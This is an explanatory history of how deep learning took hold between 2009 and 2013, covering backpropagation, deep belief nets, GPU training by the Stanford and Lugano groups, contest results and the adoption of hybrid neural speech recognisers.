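# The rise of deep learning, 2009 to 2013: methods, data, computing power and adoption

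## Neural networks and their rivals in 2009

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, the part of computer science in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to examples. It uses deep neural networks, which consist of many simple computing units arranged in layers, with each layer working on the output of the layer below. Between 2009 and 2013, deep learning went from a minority interest to the leading method for recognising speech and objects in photographs, and large companies began to buy and deploy it.

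The basic ideas behind neural networks were decades old by 2009. The Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built networks with a single layer of adjustable weights in the late 1950s. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, written for the Computer History Museum, Hsu (2025) recounts that AI researchers had largely rejected the approach by the early 1970s and that cognitive scientists in San Diego revived it in the 1980s. It then went out of fashion again. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a former Princeton graduate student remembers an AI course from the autumn of 2008 in which the lecture and the textbook both left the impression that neural networks had become a backwater.

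### How a layered network learns

In a neural network that reads handwritten digits, the bottom layer holds the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the next layer multiplies each of those numbers by a weight (sources of the period also write "parameter" or "connection"), adds up the products and a constant of its own, called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve. The usual curve in 2009 was the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a network with more than one of them counts as deep. The top layer has ten units, one per digit, and the softmax function turns their totals into probabilities that add up to one.

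Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. For a classifier, the natural choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If the network makes a confident mistake and assigns only 0.1 to the right digit, the loss is 2.3. Learning means finding weights that make the average loss small. It is hard to know which way to move each weight, because there may be a million of them and changing any one alters everything computed in the layers above it.

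Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It starts at the output and works backward, using the result from each layer to compute the one before it. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) traces the idea to the control theory of the early 1960s and credits David Rumelhart and others with popularizing it for neural networks in 1986.

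A network with two weights and no biases is enough to show how this works. A single input, equal to 1, feeds one hidden logistic unit through a weight w₁ = 0, and that unit feeds one logistic output through w₂ = 1. The hidden unit gives 0.5 and the output is 0.62. If the right answer is 1, the loss is 0.47.

- With this curve and this loss, the slope at the output unit is simply the output minus the target, −0.38.
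- The slope for w₂ is that figure times what arrived through w₂: −0.38 × 0.5 = −0.19.
- For w₁ the signal has further to travel. It passes down through w₂ (times 1), then through the slope of the hidden unit's curve (times 0.25), then meets the input (times 1), which gives −0.09.

Each weight now moves in the direction opposite to its slope, and a step size called the learning rate controls how far. With a learning rate of 1, w₂ becomes 1.19 and w₁ becomes 0.09. The same input now produces an output of 0.65, with a loss of 0.43.

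Training repeats this step many times. Computing the slopes over the whole training set before each step is wasteful, so practitioners estimate them from a small random batch of examples, which makes the direction noisier. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. LeCun and colleagues found that it is usually considerably faster than using the whole set when the set is large and contains many similar examples. A common refinement, momentum, adds part of the previous step to the next one, which reduces the zigzagging.

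The goal, though, is a low error on examples that the network has never seen. A flexible network can overfit, which means that it fits accidents of its training set and so does very well on the training examples but badly on new ones. LeCun and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the gap between the two error rates is roughly k(h/P)^α, where P is the number of training examples, h is the machine's capacity to fit varied patterns, k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. Four times as many examples should thus cut the gap to between a half and a quarter of its size. More capacity widens the gap, so a large network with few examples was a poor choice.

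### Sharing weights across an image

Images make the capacity problem worse because they have so many pixels. A fully connected network also has to learn to recognize a pen stroke separately in each place it might appear. A convolutional network avoids both problems. Each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and units at different positions use the same weights, so one small filter in effect slides over the whole image and responds wherever its pattern appears.

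LeNet-5, the digit reader that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, shows how much convolution reduces the number of parameters a network has to learn. Its input is 32 by 32 pixels. The first layer has six filters, each of which covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and produces a map of 28 by 28 outputs. The layer has 4,704 units and 122,304 connections but only 156 free parameters: 25 weights and a bias for each filter. If every unit had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would have about 4.8 million weights. The whole network has 345,308 connections and about 60,000 free parameters.

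The first two filter layers each feed into a layer that averages neighbouring outputs in 2-by-2 blocks. This averaging is meant to discard some information about a stroke's exact position, because that position varies between writers. Later layers combine strokes into larger shapes.

NCR, a maker of banking machines, sold check readers that used LeNet-5, and they read millions of checks a month. But researchers had poor results when they tried to apply neural networks to larger and more complex images, and some of them moved to other projects, according to Understanding AI.

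### What researchers used instead

Most recognition systems of the time had two parts. The first was a set of measurements, designed by experts, that reduced an image or a sound to a short list of informative numbers called hand-engineered features. The second was a general-purpose classifier that learned from those numbers. Bengio (2009), in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, described the state of the art in computer vision as a sequence of such steps. A system might begin with edge detectors, make their output insensitive to changes of contrast, look for the most frequent patterns, and pass the result to a fairly simple classifier. A decade earlier, LeCun and colleagues had pointed out that the accuracy of such systems depended largely on the designer's skill at devising features, and that this work had to be redone for each new problem.

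The classifier was often a support vector machine. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the most persistent advocate of neural networks, explained the method in a conference tutorial, *Deep Belief Nets* (2007). Each training example becomes a feature whose value is the similarity between that example and the new case. An optimisation procedure then picks the most useful examples and sets their weights. The procedure has a single best solution and reliably finds it, unlike the training of a deep network. Hinton thought the method had all the limits of Rosenblatt's single-layer machine, but he conceded that many researchers had dropped multilayer networks in the 1990s because support vector machines worked better.

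The standard speech recognition systems in 2009 combined hidden Markov models, which handle the timing of speech, with Gaussian mixture models, which score how well a slice of sound fits each stage of a word. Some twenty years earlier, researchers had tried using neural networks with one hidden layer in place of the mixture models. The networks' advantage was too small for them to replace the mixture models, as Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) acknowledge in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, and they ended up supplying extra features to the existing systems.

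### Why deep networks looked impractical

Deeper networks that started from random weights consistently performed worse than shallower ones, even though a network with four layers can represent anything that a network with three can. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, surveying the field in 2009, knew of no successful attempt before 2006 to train networks with more than one or two hidden layers, except for convolutional networks.

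The small example above shows one possible cause. The signal passed down to w₁ was multiplied by the slope of the logistic curve, which is never more than 0.25. With weights of about 1, a chain of five such units multiplies the signal by less than a thousandth, so the lowest weights hardly change. Real networks have many paths and weights of many sizes, so the signal may also grow very large. Hinton and colleagues note in their 2012 speech review that slopes in different layers have very different sizes unless the experimenter chooses the initial scale of the weights carefully.

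Bengio was more cautious about the cause. Researchers had established that the signal vanished in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and so behave like very deep networks, but for ordinary deep networks this was still a hypothesis. He noted that when deep networks failed, training error fell to zero while error on new examples stayed high. Given enough units, the top two layers could fit the training set by themselves, even if the layers below had learned almost nothing and only scrambled the image.

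Experts also disagreed about where training got stuck. Hinton's tutorial lists poor local optima, meaning dead ends from which every small step makes the loss worse, among the faults of backpropagation. In 1998, LeCun, Bengio and colleagues had written that local minima did not seem to be a major problem in practice, and that this was something of a theoretical mystery. By 2009 Bengio wrote of "apparent" local minima, leaving open whether a stronger optimiser might have escaped them. Convolutional networks complicated any simple explanation, since they trained well with five, six or seven layers. Bengio suggested that having few inputs per unit might help, an idea he called untested, or that the networks' built-in structure might already put them near a good solution.

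Datasets were also small. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, had 60,000 training images. Caltech 101, a benchmark for recognising objects, had about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, or roughly 90 per category. Fei-Fei Li, who built it as a doctoral student, said much later that everyone then worked "with a tiny bit of data". Computers were slow too, and few researchers had thought of training networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once.

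Hsu, looking back in 2025, emphasizes these last two shortages, arguing that neural networks needed the web's data and the GPU's speed before they could consistently beat their rivals. In the 2000s, the people closest to the problem mostly blamed the training procedure, so they set out to fix it.

### The 2006 recipe

Neural network researchers had a small institutional home at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others won its approval for a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. Yann LeCun, the designer of LeNet-5, and Andrew Ng were early members. The first summer school, in 2005, brought 28 participants to Toronto for a week. These details come from CIFAR's own celebratory account, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024),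 but Hinton's 2007 slides do carry CIFAR's name above the university's.

*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) revived interest in deep networks. Its premise is that a label provides very little information to learn from, since naming one of ten digits takes just over three bits, while the image has 784 pixels. The network therefore first learns what images look like without labels, and uses the labels afterwards.

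The building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine, or RBM. It has one layer of visible units, which hold the data, and one layer of hidden units, which come to act as feature detectors. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, in both directions, but there are no connections within a layer. Leaving out the biases, each joint setting of the units has an energy, E = −Σ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ, where vᵢ and hⱼ are the states (0 or 1) of a visible and a hidden unit and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The machine assigns high probability to settings with low energy. Training should therefore lower the energy of real images and raise that of everything else, and a shortcut called contrastive divergence does this approximately:

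1. Put a training image on the visible units and switch each hidden unit on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its weighted input.
2. Run the connections backwards from those hidden units to produce a reconstruction of the image.
3. Update the hidden units once more, this time from the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight by Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction), where ε is the learning rate and the angle brackets stand for how often the two units are on together.

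The weight between a pixel and a feature grows if the two are active together more often in real images than in the machine's reconstructions, and shrinks if this happens less often. The weight stops changing when the two rates match.

Researchers can build a deeper network by freezing the first RBM, treating the activity of its hidden units as a new set of images, and training a second RBM on that. They can add a third in the same way. The resulting stack is called a deep belief net. Hinton and colleagues proved that each added layer improves a lower bound on the probability that the model gives to the data, as long as the layers are of equal size and the learning is exact. They acknowledged that the guarantee does not hold in practice, because contrastive divergence is not exact.

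Their test network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. Training it one layer at a time took a few hours per layer on an ordinary processor and gave an error rate of 2.49% on MNIST's 10,000 test digits. Fine-tuning all the layers together, and then continuing on the full training set, lowered this to 1.25% after about a week in all. The method differed in two ways from the one that later became standard. It used the digit labels as extra inputs, alongside the features, when training the top RBM, and it fine-tuned the network with alternating upward and downward passes, which kept it able to generate digits as well as recognise them. In the later version, experimenters pretrained the stack without labels, used the resulting weights to initialise an ordinary network, and fine-tuned that network with labels and backpropagation.

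| Method | Error on MNIST test digits |
|---|---|
| *No knowledge of image layout* | |
| Deep belief net | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, two hidden layers | 1.51% |
| *With knowledge of image layout* | |
| Convolutional network (LeNet-5) | 0.95% |
| Convolutional network, extra distorted digits | 0.4% |

The lead over the support vector machine was only fifteen digits in 10,000. When Hinton and colleagues left the network training for six more weeks, its error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, a range larger than the lead. Convolutional networks trained with plain backpropagation were already well ahead. The result was new because a deep network without any built-in knowledge of images had trained properly. Other groups soon got similar results by replacing RBMs with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. By 2009 Bengio could list applications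 from robotics to language processing. He regarded layer-by-layer unsupervised learning as a crucial part of every successful method so far for training deep networks, though it took a few more years to settle whether it was.

The best convolutional result in the table came from enlarging the training set with distorted copies of the digits. Hinton and colleagues had not tried this with their deep belief net, partly because fine-tuning was still too slow.

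## Training image networks on graphics cards, 2009–2012

Hinton's deep belief net had taken about a week to train on an ordinary processor (CPU). At that speed, few researchers could try a network ten times larger or keep generating distorted copies of every training image. Between 2009 and 2012, groups at Stanford and in Lugano, Switzerland, sped up training by using graphics cards made for video games.

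### Why a graphics card suits the work

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 units, for example, has 45 million weights. To run a batch of 192 examples through it, a computer multiplies a 192-by-4,096 table of inputs by a 4,096-by-11,008 table of weights. The result has about 2.1 million entries, each a sum of 4,096 products. No entry depends on any other, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could compute them all at once. Backpropagation adds two more multiplications of the same size. One passes the error signal to the layer below, and the other calculates the slope of the error with respect to each weight.

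Convolutional layers can also be computed as matrix products. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) "unrolled" these layers by making each image patch a row in one matrix and each filter a column in another. Multiplying the two matrices gives the same result as sliding the filters over the image.

A CPU has a few fast cores and uses much of its silicon for caches and control circuits, while a GPU uses more of its silicon for arithmetic. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, which both the Stanford and the Lugano group used, had 240 simple cores. It kept thousands of threads (small independent strands of a program) active at once, and when some had to wait for data, it switched to others that were ready.

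Waiting for data was the main obstacle to speed. The card's memory could deliver about 100 gigabytes a second, or 25 billion weights at four bytes each. If the card used each weight for only one example before fetching the next, its cores would manage only about 100 million multiplications a second each, far below their capacity. With a batch of 192 examples, it could use each weight 192 times per fetch. A convolutional layer reuses weights even within a single example, because it applies the same filter at every position. Moving data between the computer's main memory and the card was another bottleneck, and a program that did so at every step could lose most of the speed gained by using the card. The GTX 280 in the Stanford experiments also had only one gigabyte of memory, which limited the size of the network. The builders of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, split their network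 across two cards.

Researchers had tried graphics cards for neural networks well before 2009. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, reported a 20-fold speedup for a text-detection system. A year later, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, ran a two-layer network a little over three times as fast as a 3 GHz Pentium 4 could. According to Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, the only way to use a GPU until 2007 was to translate the problem into a set of graphical operations, and the resulting code was hard to write and debug. That year Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language similar to C, which let researchers write a network's arithmetic directly.

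### A hundred million weights at Stanford

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng used CUDA to speed up the unsupervised layer-by-layer training that Hinton had introduced. The belief nets they found in earlier papers had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights, and they wanted to train nets with 100 million.

The usual way to share work among processors is to give each one different examples and add up the results. This suits stochastic gradient descent poorly, since every update starts from the weights that the previous update left behind. (Google later pursued large-scale parallel training anyway, with 16,000 CPU cores.) A GPU can instead divide the work inside a single update. Raina and colleagues arranged the training so that very little data had to travel to or from the card:

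1. Put all the weights in the card's own memory and leave them there until training ends. At four bytes each, 100 million weights take up 400 megabytes.
2. Now and then, copy a large block of unlabelled images onto the card.
3. Take a small batch from that block and compute the whole contrastive-divergence update on the card. Separate groups of threads can handle separate images, and the threads within a group handle separate units.
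4. Repeat, and copy the weights back only at the end.

They timed the training of single restricted Boltzmann machines of four sizes on a graphics card and on a 3.16 GHz dual-core CPU running a highly optimised library for matrix arithmetic. The times below are for one million training examples.

| Weights | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
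| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

The often-quoted 70-fold speedup therefore applies to the largest fully connected layers. Raina and colleagues attribute the rise in speedup to large matrices, which give the card enough independent work to keep it busy while it waits. But their timings suggest that the rise came more from the CPU slowing disproportionately on larger networks. Between the second row and the last, the number of weights grows eleven-fold. The GPU took nine times as long, roughly in proportion, while the CPU took 42 times as long.

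The four-layer network, with 96 million weights, gained less speed from the GPU. Each unit took input from only a patch of the image, and patches did not share weights. This design replaces a few large matrix products with many small ones, and the GPU ran two single-layer models of this kind only about ten times faster than the CPU did. That was still enough to cut the four-layer network's training from several weeks to about a day. Raina and colleagues measured only running time and did not test whether the larger network recognised anything better than a small one.

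### Plain backpropagation in Lugano

Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and their colleagues, working with Jürgen Schmidhuber at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, used the same model of card to test whether pretraining was necessary. Researchers believed that deep networks trained by backpropagation alone did not work, but in their 2010 paper Cireşan and colleagues pointed out that nobody had been able to train such networks for very long, so the networks might only need more time.

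Their networks were deliberately old-fashioned, with two to nine fully connected hidden layers, small random starting weights, and no convolution, pretraining or momentum. The only elaborate step was distorting all the MNIST training digits afresh before every pass. A program stretched or shrank each digit by up to about 15 or 20%, rotated or slanted it by up to 15 degrees, and warped it with a smooth random field that imitated the tremor of a writer's hand. The maximum angle was halved for ones and sevens because they look alike. The network rarely trained on exactly the same image twice, so it had little chance to memorise its training set.

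The best of the five networks had 12.1 million weights and hidden layers of 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 units. It misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, and for 30 of those its second-ranked answer was correct. Training took 114.5 hours. Cireşan and colleagues reported that the GPU was 40 times faster than a CPU, so the same run on a CPU would have taken about six months.

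The previous record was 0.39%, held by a convolutional network with unsupervised pretraining. Four fewer errors is a small lead, since chance could easily change a count of 35 by about six. More importantly, a method that most researchers had written off now matched the best. The result is not directly comparable with the 1.25% of Hinton's belief net, which was trained without distorted digits. The Lugano group did not train a pretrained network of the same size on the same distorted digits, so the experiment could not show whether pretraining would have helped further. It did show that a deep network could perform well without pretraining, given enough computing power and a nearly endless supply of examples. Cireşan and colleagues concluded more broadly that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

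### The convolutional network later called DanNet

A year later the group moved to convolutional networks. Earlier GPU versions of these networks had fixed designs that suited the hardware. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described a program that let the group change the number of layers and the number and size of the filters. Schmidhuber later named the network DanNet, after Dan Cireşan.

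DanNet resembled LeNet-5, but the main difference was that it kept only the largest of neighbouring outputs, a step called max-pooling, instead of averaging them. In the backward pass, a unit in a lower layer receives error signals from many units above it. If each of those units added its share to the same memory location, the additions would have to be done one at a time. The program avoided this by assigning each lower unit a thread, which identified the units above that the lower unit fed and collected their signals.

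The GPU version ran 10 to 60 times faster than the group's optimised CPU version, with the largest gains for the largest networks. For one large network, one pass through the training images took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. This speed let the group compare many designs. On MNIST, the error fell from 1.02% with two hidden layers to 0.55% with three, 0.38% with four and 0.35% with seven, although the networks differed in width as well as depth.

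The group also set records on two collections of object pictures. One of them, CIFAR-10, contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds and planes, each only 32 by 32 pixels. DanNet's error rate on it was 19.51%, down from the previous best of 20.40%. Much of this accuracy came from simply shifting the training images at random by up to 5%, which cut the error from 28.9% to 20.3%. Tripling the number of filters lowered it by less than one further percentage point and took nearly five times as much computation.

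On NORB, a set of stereo photographs of toys, the record error rate of 2.53% depended not only on learned features but also on a first layer of fixed contrast filters that the researchers had designed. Without these filters, the error rate was 4.71%. Cireşan and colleagues thought NORB was unusual because its training set has only five toys per class. The same filters made results on CIFAR-10 slightly worse.

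### Averaging several networks

Once a network takes hours to train instead of months, a researcher can train dozens and average their outputs. Suppose three networks classify a smudged 7, assigning probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to "7" and the rest to "1". The third network is wrong, but the average for "7" is 0.57, so the combined answer is right. Averaging helps only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes, so Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, started each network from different random weights and gave the networks differently prepared images.

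For MNIST, Cireşan and colleagues rescaled the digits to six different widths, kept the originals as a seventh version, and trained five networks on each. The 35 networks had an average error of 0.44%. Averaging their predictions reduced the error to 0.23%, close to the human error rate of about 0.2% that the researchers cite. A single network trained on all seven versions had an error of 0.52%, so the gain came from averaging, not from the extra versions. The size of the gain depended on the images. Five networks trained on digits 12 pixels wide had an average error of 0.44% and a combined error of 0.26%, while five trained on the original digits improved only from 0.47% to 0.46%. On CIFAR-10, combining eight networks reduced the error from an average of 17.42% to 11.21%.

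Each MNIST network took almost 14 hours to train, so training the whole committee took about 20 days of GPU time.

### Traffic signs, machines and people

The best-known test of the Lugano networks was a contest run by researchers in Bochum and Copenhagen. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011) filmed about ten hours of driving on German roads and cut more than 50,000 images of signs, in 43 classes, from the footage for *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*. The smallest images were 15 by 15 pixels. Each physical sign appeared in 30 images, taken as the car approached it, and the organisers put all 30 in the same set, either training or test.

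More than 20 teams entered the online first round. The Lugano team got 98.98% of the images right, and Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun of New York University, also using a convolutional network, got 98.97%, a difference of about one image. In *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks* (2011), Sermanet and LeCun give the human score for this round as 98.81%. The winning entry averaged a convolutional network with a smaller network that used hand-engineered rather than learned features.

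For the final, held at a neural network conference in California in August 2011, the Lugano team dropped the smaller network and used 25 convolutional networks. They trained five on the original images and five on each of four versions with adjusted contrast. Training took 37 hours on four GPUs. The organisers published the results in *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012).

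| Entrant | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Lugano, 25 convolutional networks | 99.46% |
| Best single person | 99.22% |
| Average person | 98.84% |
| Sermanet and LeCun, convolutional network | 98.31% |
| 500 decision trees, hand-engineered features | 96.14% |
| Linear classifier, hand-engineered features | 95.68% |

The human scores come from two experiments. In one, 32 people each labelled about 400 images by clicking on the matching sign, together covering the test set once. In the other, the organisers tested eight people on 500 images, picked the best, and had that person label all 12,630 test images over several sessions. In both experiments, participants saw each image in its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast.

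Schmidhuber's group describes the result as twice as good as human performance, which is right for the average person, whose error rate was 1.16% against the committee's 0.54%. The best single person had an error rate of 0.78%, so the committee made a little under a third fewer errors. Stallkamp and colleagues found this gap statistically significant (p = 0.014), but their test compared results image by image, and the images came in groups of 30 from only about 420 physical signs. One overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the committee's errors, so adding or removing a few signs could have changed the margin noticeably.

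The people and the networks also failed on different images. Over 70% of the best person's errors were on speed-limit signs, whose digits blur at low resolution. That person made no mistakes on signs with a distinctive shape, such as the right-of-way diamond that the committee misclassified. Unlike drivers, the people tested could not see a sign grow larger as they approached it and did not know what road it was on. The networks were at least as good as careful people at labelling small, cropped pictures, which is what the contest measured.

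### Who was first?

Many accounts dated the breakthrough in image recognition to AlexNet's win in the ImageNet contest in autumn 2012. Schmidhuber has objected ever since. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), an early statement of his objection, lists the 2010 digit result as proof that plain backpropagation on GPUs was enough. It also dates deep learning's first contest victories to 2009, when recurrent networks won three connected handwriting competitions.

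Schmidhuber (2021) argues in *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution* that the one thing that mattered at the time was training known kinds of convolutional network much faster on GPUs. DanNet won four contests in a row before AlexNet won any: Chinese handwriting in May 2011, traffic signs that August, and in 2012 the segmentation of images and the detection of dividing cells in cancer tissue. Schmidhuber regards AlexNet as a similar network. It used a simpler kind of unit and dropout, which switches off units at random during training. He accepts that both helped but denies that either was needed to win. He does not claim to have been the first to use GPUs, and credits Oh and Jung with a 20-fold speedup and Chellapilla's group with a four-fold one.

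The dates support him. The technical report on DanNet is from January 2011, and his team ranked first in the traffic-sign organisers' own tables. He also claims in the title of his post that DanNet set off the change in computer vision, but this is harder to show.

In 2011, a researcher could reasonably doubt that the Lugano results on small datasets would carry over to ordinary photographs. Traffic signs are designed to be easy to recognise, and the contest images were already cropped around them. Even the linear classifier got more than 95% of them right. Sermanet and LeCun reached 97.33% with random features, which suggests that the task did not depend heavily on learning good ones. CIFAR-10 had only ten classes and tiny pictures, while the ImageNet contest involved choosing among 1,000 categories for ordinary photographs.

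The training sets used in Lugano were not always small. For Chinese handwriting, Cireşan and colleagues used about 939,000 images of 3,755 characters in a 2012 paper, more classes than the ImageNet contest had. They cut the error on scanned characters from 10.01% to 6.5%, and estimated that training without a GPU would have taken over a year. But the images were isolated characters, scaled to 40 by 40 pixels, with no background clutter, and they resembled the problems on which convolutional networks had been succeeding since the 1990s.

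Schmidhuber dates DanNet's arrival in the computer vision community to July 2012, when his group presented it at CVPR, the field's leading conference. AlexNet's victory came only a few months later, so the wider field had little time to respond to DanNet before it saw AlexNet.

In an earlier polemic, *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber (2015) proposed that whoever invents a method should get credit for inventing it, and whoever popularises it should get credit only for that. By this rule, the Lugano group deserves credit for showing, before AlexNet, that deep convolutional networks trained on GPUs could win image recognition contests, and the Toronto group that built AlexNet deserves credit for convincing most vision researchers.

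## Speech recognition from a 2009 workshop to Android phones

Speech recognition was the first field in which large companies replaced their existing methods with deep networks. In *From Speech Recognition to Language and Multimodal Processing* (2015), Li Deng describes large-scale speech recognition as deep learning's first and most convincing success. Deng, a Microsoft researcher, took part in the work and is not a neutral judge, but the dates support him. Toronto students presented a promising laboratory result in December 2009, and Android phones relied on the method by the summer of 2012. Adoption was easier because a speech recogniser consists of separate parts, and engineers could replace one with a neural network without changing the others.

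### The recogniser that networks had to beat

A speech recogniser searches for the words W that best explain a recorded sound O, meaning the words that maximise p(O|W) × p(W). An acoustic model estimates p(O|W), which is how likely those words are to produce that sound. A language model uses large amounts of text to estimate p(W), which is how likely people are to say those words.

To connect words with sound, the recogniser first looks up each word in a pronunciation dictionary. "Mom", for example, becomes three phones (single speech sounds): m, aa, m. The recogniser divides each phone into states, usually three, for its beginning, middle and end, so "mom" has nine states in a row. It also cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond slices called frames, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. If someone takes 0.4 seconds to say "mom", the recogniser has to assign about 40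 frames to the nine states.

The hidden Markov model handles this timing. At each frame, the speaker either stays in the current state or moves to the next, and each choice has a probability. A drawn-out vowel spends more frames in the same state. A program called the decoder searches possible words and timings for the combination with the best total score.

For that it needs one more number, p(frame|state), which measures how well a frame fits a state. In 2009 this number came from a Gaussian mixture model. A frame described by 39 measurements is a point in a 39-dimensional space. The model uses bell-shaped clouds to cover the region where a state's frames usually fall, then adds up the heights of the clouds at the point for the new frame. One Microsoft recogniser had 9,304 states with 40 clouds each, a total of about 372,000 clouds.

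Mixture models had several advantages. In the slides *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning*, Vanhoucke (2013), the former technical lead of Google's research on recognition quality, notes that engineers could train more than 50 million parameters on a billion frames in a few days. Running a mixture model also took little computation, because the decoder only had to score the states it was currently considering. Engineers could also adapt the models effectively to a speaker's voice. The best systems recognised a recording, adapted to the speaker, recognised it again and repeated the cycle. Vanhoucke thought the resulting complexity kept newcomers out of the field.

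To save computation, engineers used clouds that could stretch only along the axes of the space, which works well only if the measurements are nearly uncorrelated. Hinton and colleagues, in their 2012 speech review, compare the problem to describing points close to the surface of a sphere. A suitable model needs only a few parameters, but a mixture of such clouds needs a very large number. They argue that speech is similar, since a few moving parts of the vocal tract produce all the measurements. Neighbouring frames are also strongly correlated, so giving a mixture several frames at once helped little.

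### Replacing one part

In a hybrid recogniser, a neural network takes over the scoring of frames. The network that Google tested in 2011 worked as follows:

1. Take 11 consecutive frames, each described by the energy in 40 frequency bands. This gives 440 input numbers.
2. Pass them through four hidden layers of 2,000 units and a softmax layer with 7,969 outputs. Each output is the probability that the middle frame belongs to a particular state.
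3. Divide each probability by the share of training frames that belong to that state.
4. Give the results to the decoder in place of the mixture's scores.

The division is necessary because the network estimates p(state|frame), while the decoder needs p(frame|state). By Bayes' rule, p(frame|state) = p(state|frame) × p(frame) / p(state). The factor p(frame) is the same for every state, so leaving it out does not change which path scores highest.

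Suppose that silence makes up 20% of the training frames and the middle of a certain vowel makes up 0.1%. For one faint frame, the network assigns a probability of 0.30 to silence and 0.03 to the vowel. Dividing each probability by that state's share of the training frames gives scores of 1.5 and 30, so the vowel fits the frame 20 times better. Without the division, the decoder would score silence higher because it is common, and the recogniser would count that twice, since its other parts already account for how common each state is.

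The training labels came from the old mixture-based recogniser. Engineers gave it recordings and their transcripts, and it worked out which of 7,969 states each frame, a hundredth of a second long, most likely belonged to. This procedure, known as forced alignment, made it unnecessary to label frames by hand. The Microsoft experiments described below confirmed that a more accurate old system produced better labels and therefore a better network.

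Engineers kept the dictionary, language model, decoder and transcribed recordings. If the neural network did worse than the Gaussian mixture model, they could switch back.

The hybrid design dated from around 1990. In Microsoft Research's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (2011), Dong Yu of Microsoft explains that it had not caught on because engineers had learned to train mixtures discriminatively, and these mixtures outperformed the networks of the time on large vocabularies. Discriminative training adjusts the mixtures so that the right transcript scores higher than its competitors. As late as 2009, Brian Kingsbury of IBM cut the error rate of a hybrid with the older kind of network from 34.0% to 27.7% by training it on whole utterances, but the hybrid still performed worse than mixtures.

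### The workshop result

Hinton and two of his Toronto students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, presented their deep hybrid at a workshop of the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2009. They used TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud that researchers use to test the recognition of phones, or individual speech sounds. Because TIMIT was small, they could try many designs even though their method was slow, and they could compare their results with years of published scores.

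Their network used the 2006 method of layer-by-layer pretraining. Versions had up to eight hidden layers with a few thousand units each. In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) admit that the method relied on "a lot of intuitive guesses", because training was too slow to test the individual choices.

The network got 23.0% of phones wrong on TIMIT's standard test of 192 sentences. Ordinary mixtures had error rates of 27.7% or 25.6%, depending on whether they took neighbouring phones into account. A deep model of speech production that Deng's group had developed at Microsoft had an error rate of 24.8%. Some mixture systems did better than the network. *Summary and Future Directions* (2016), a history by members of the Microsoft team, gives error rates on the same test of 21.7% for the best discriminatively trained mixtures and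 20.0% for the best mixture system of any kind.

Vanhoucke's slides describe Deng as a reviewer of the Toronto paper who "doesn't believe a word" and asks for confusion tables, which list how often a system mistakes each sound for each other sound. Vanhoucke, a Google engineer, was giving a second-hand account four years later. Deng does not tell this story in his own history, but he describes a detailed comparison of errors. The network made many mistakes on short vowels because its input window of 11 to 25 frames took in too much of the surrounding sound. Microsoft's model handled those vowels well, but the network did much better on most other sounds. Deng and colleagues call the network's overall result "only slightly superior" to that of the best earlier single system. The Microsoft team was more impressed that such a different system, at such an early stage, made different mistakes.

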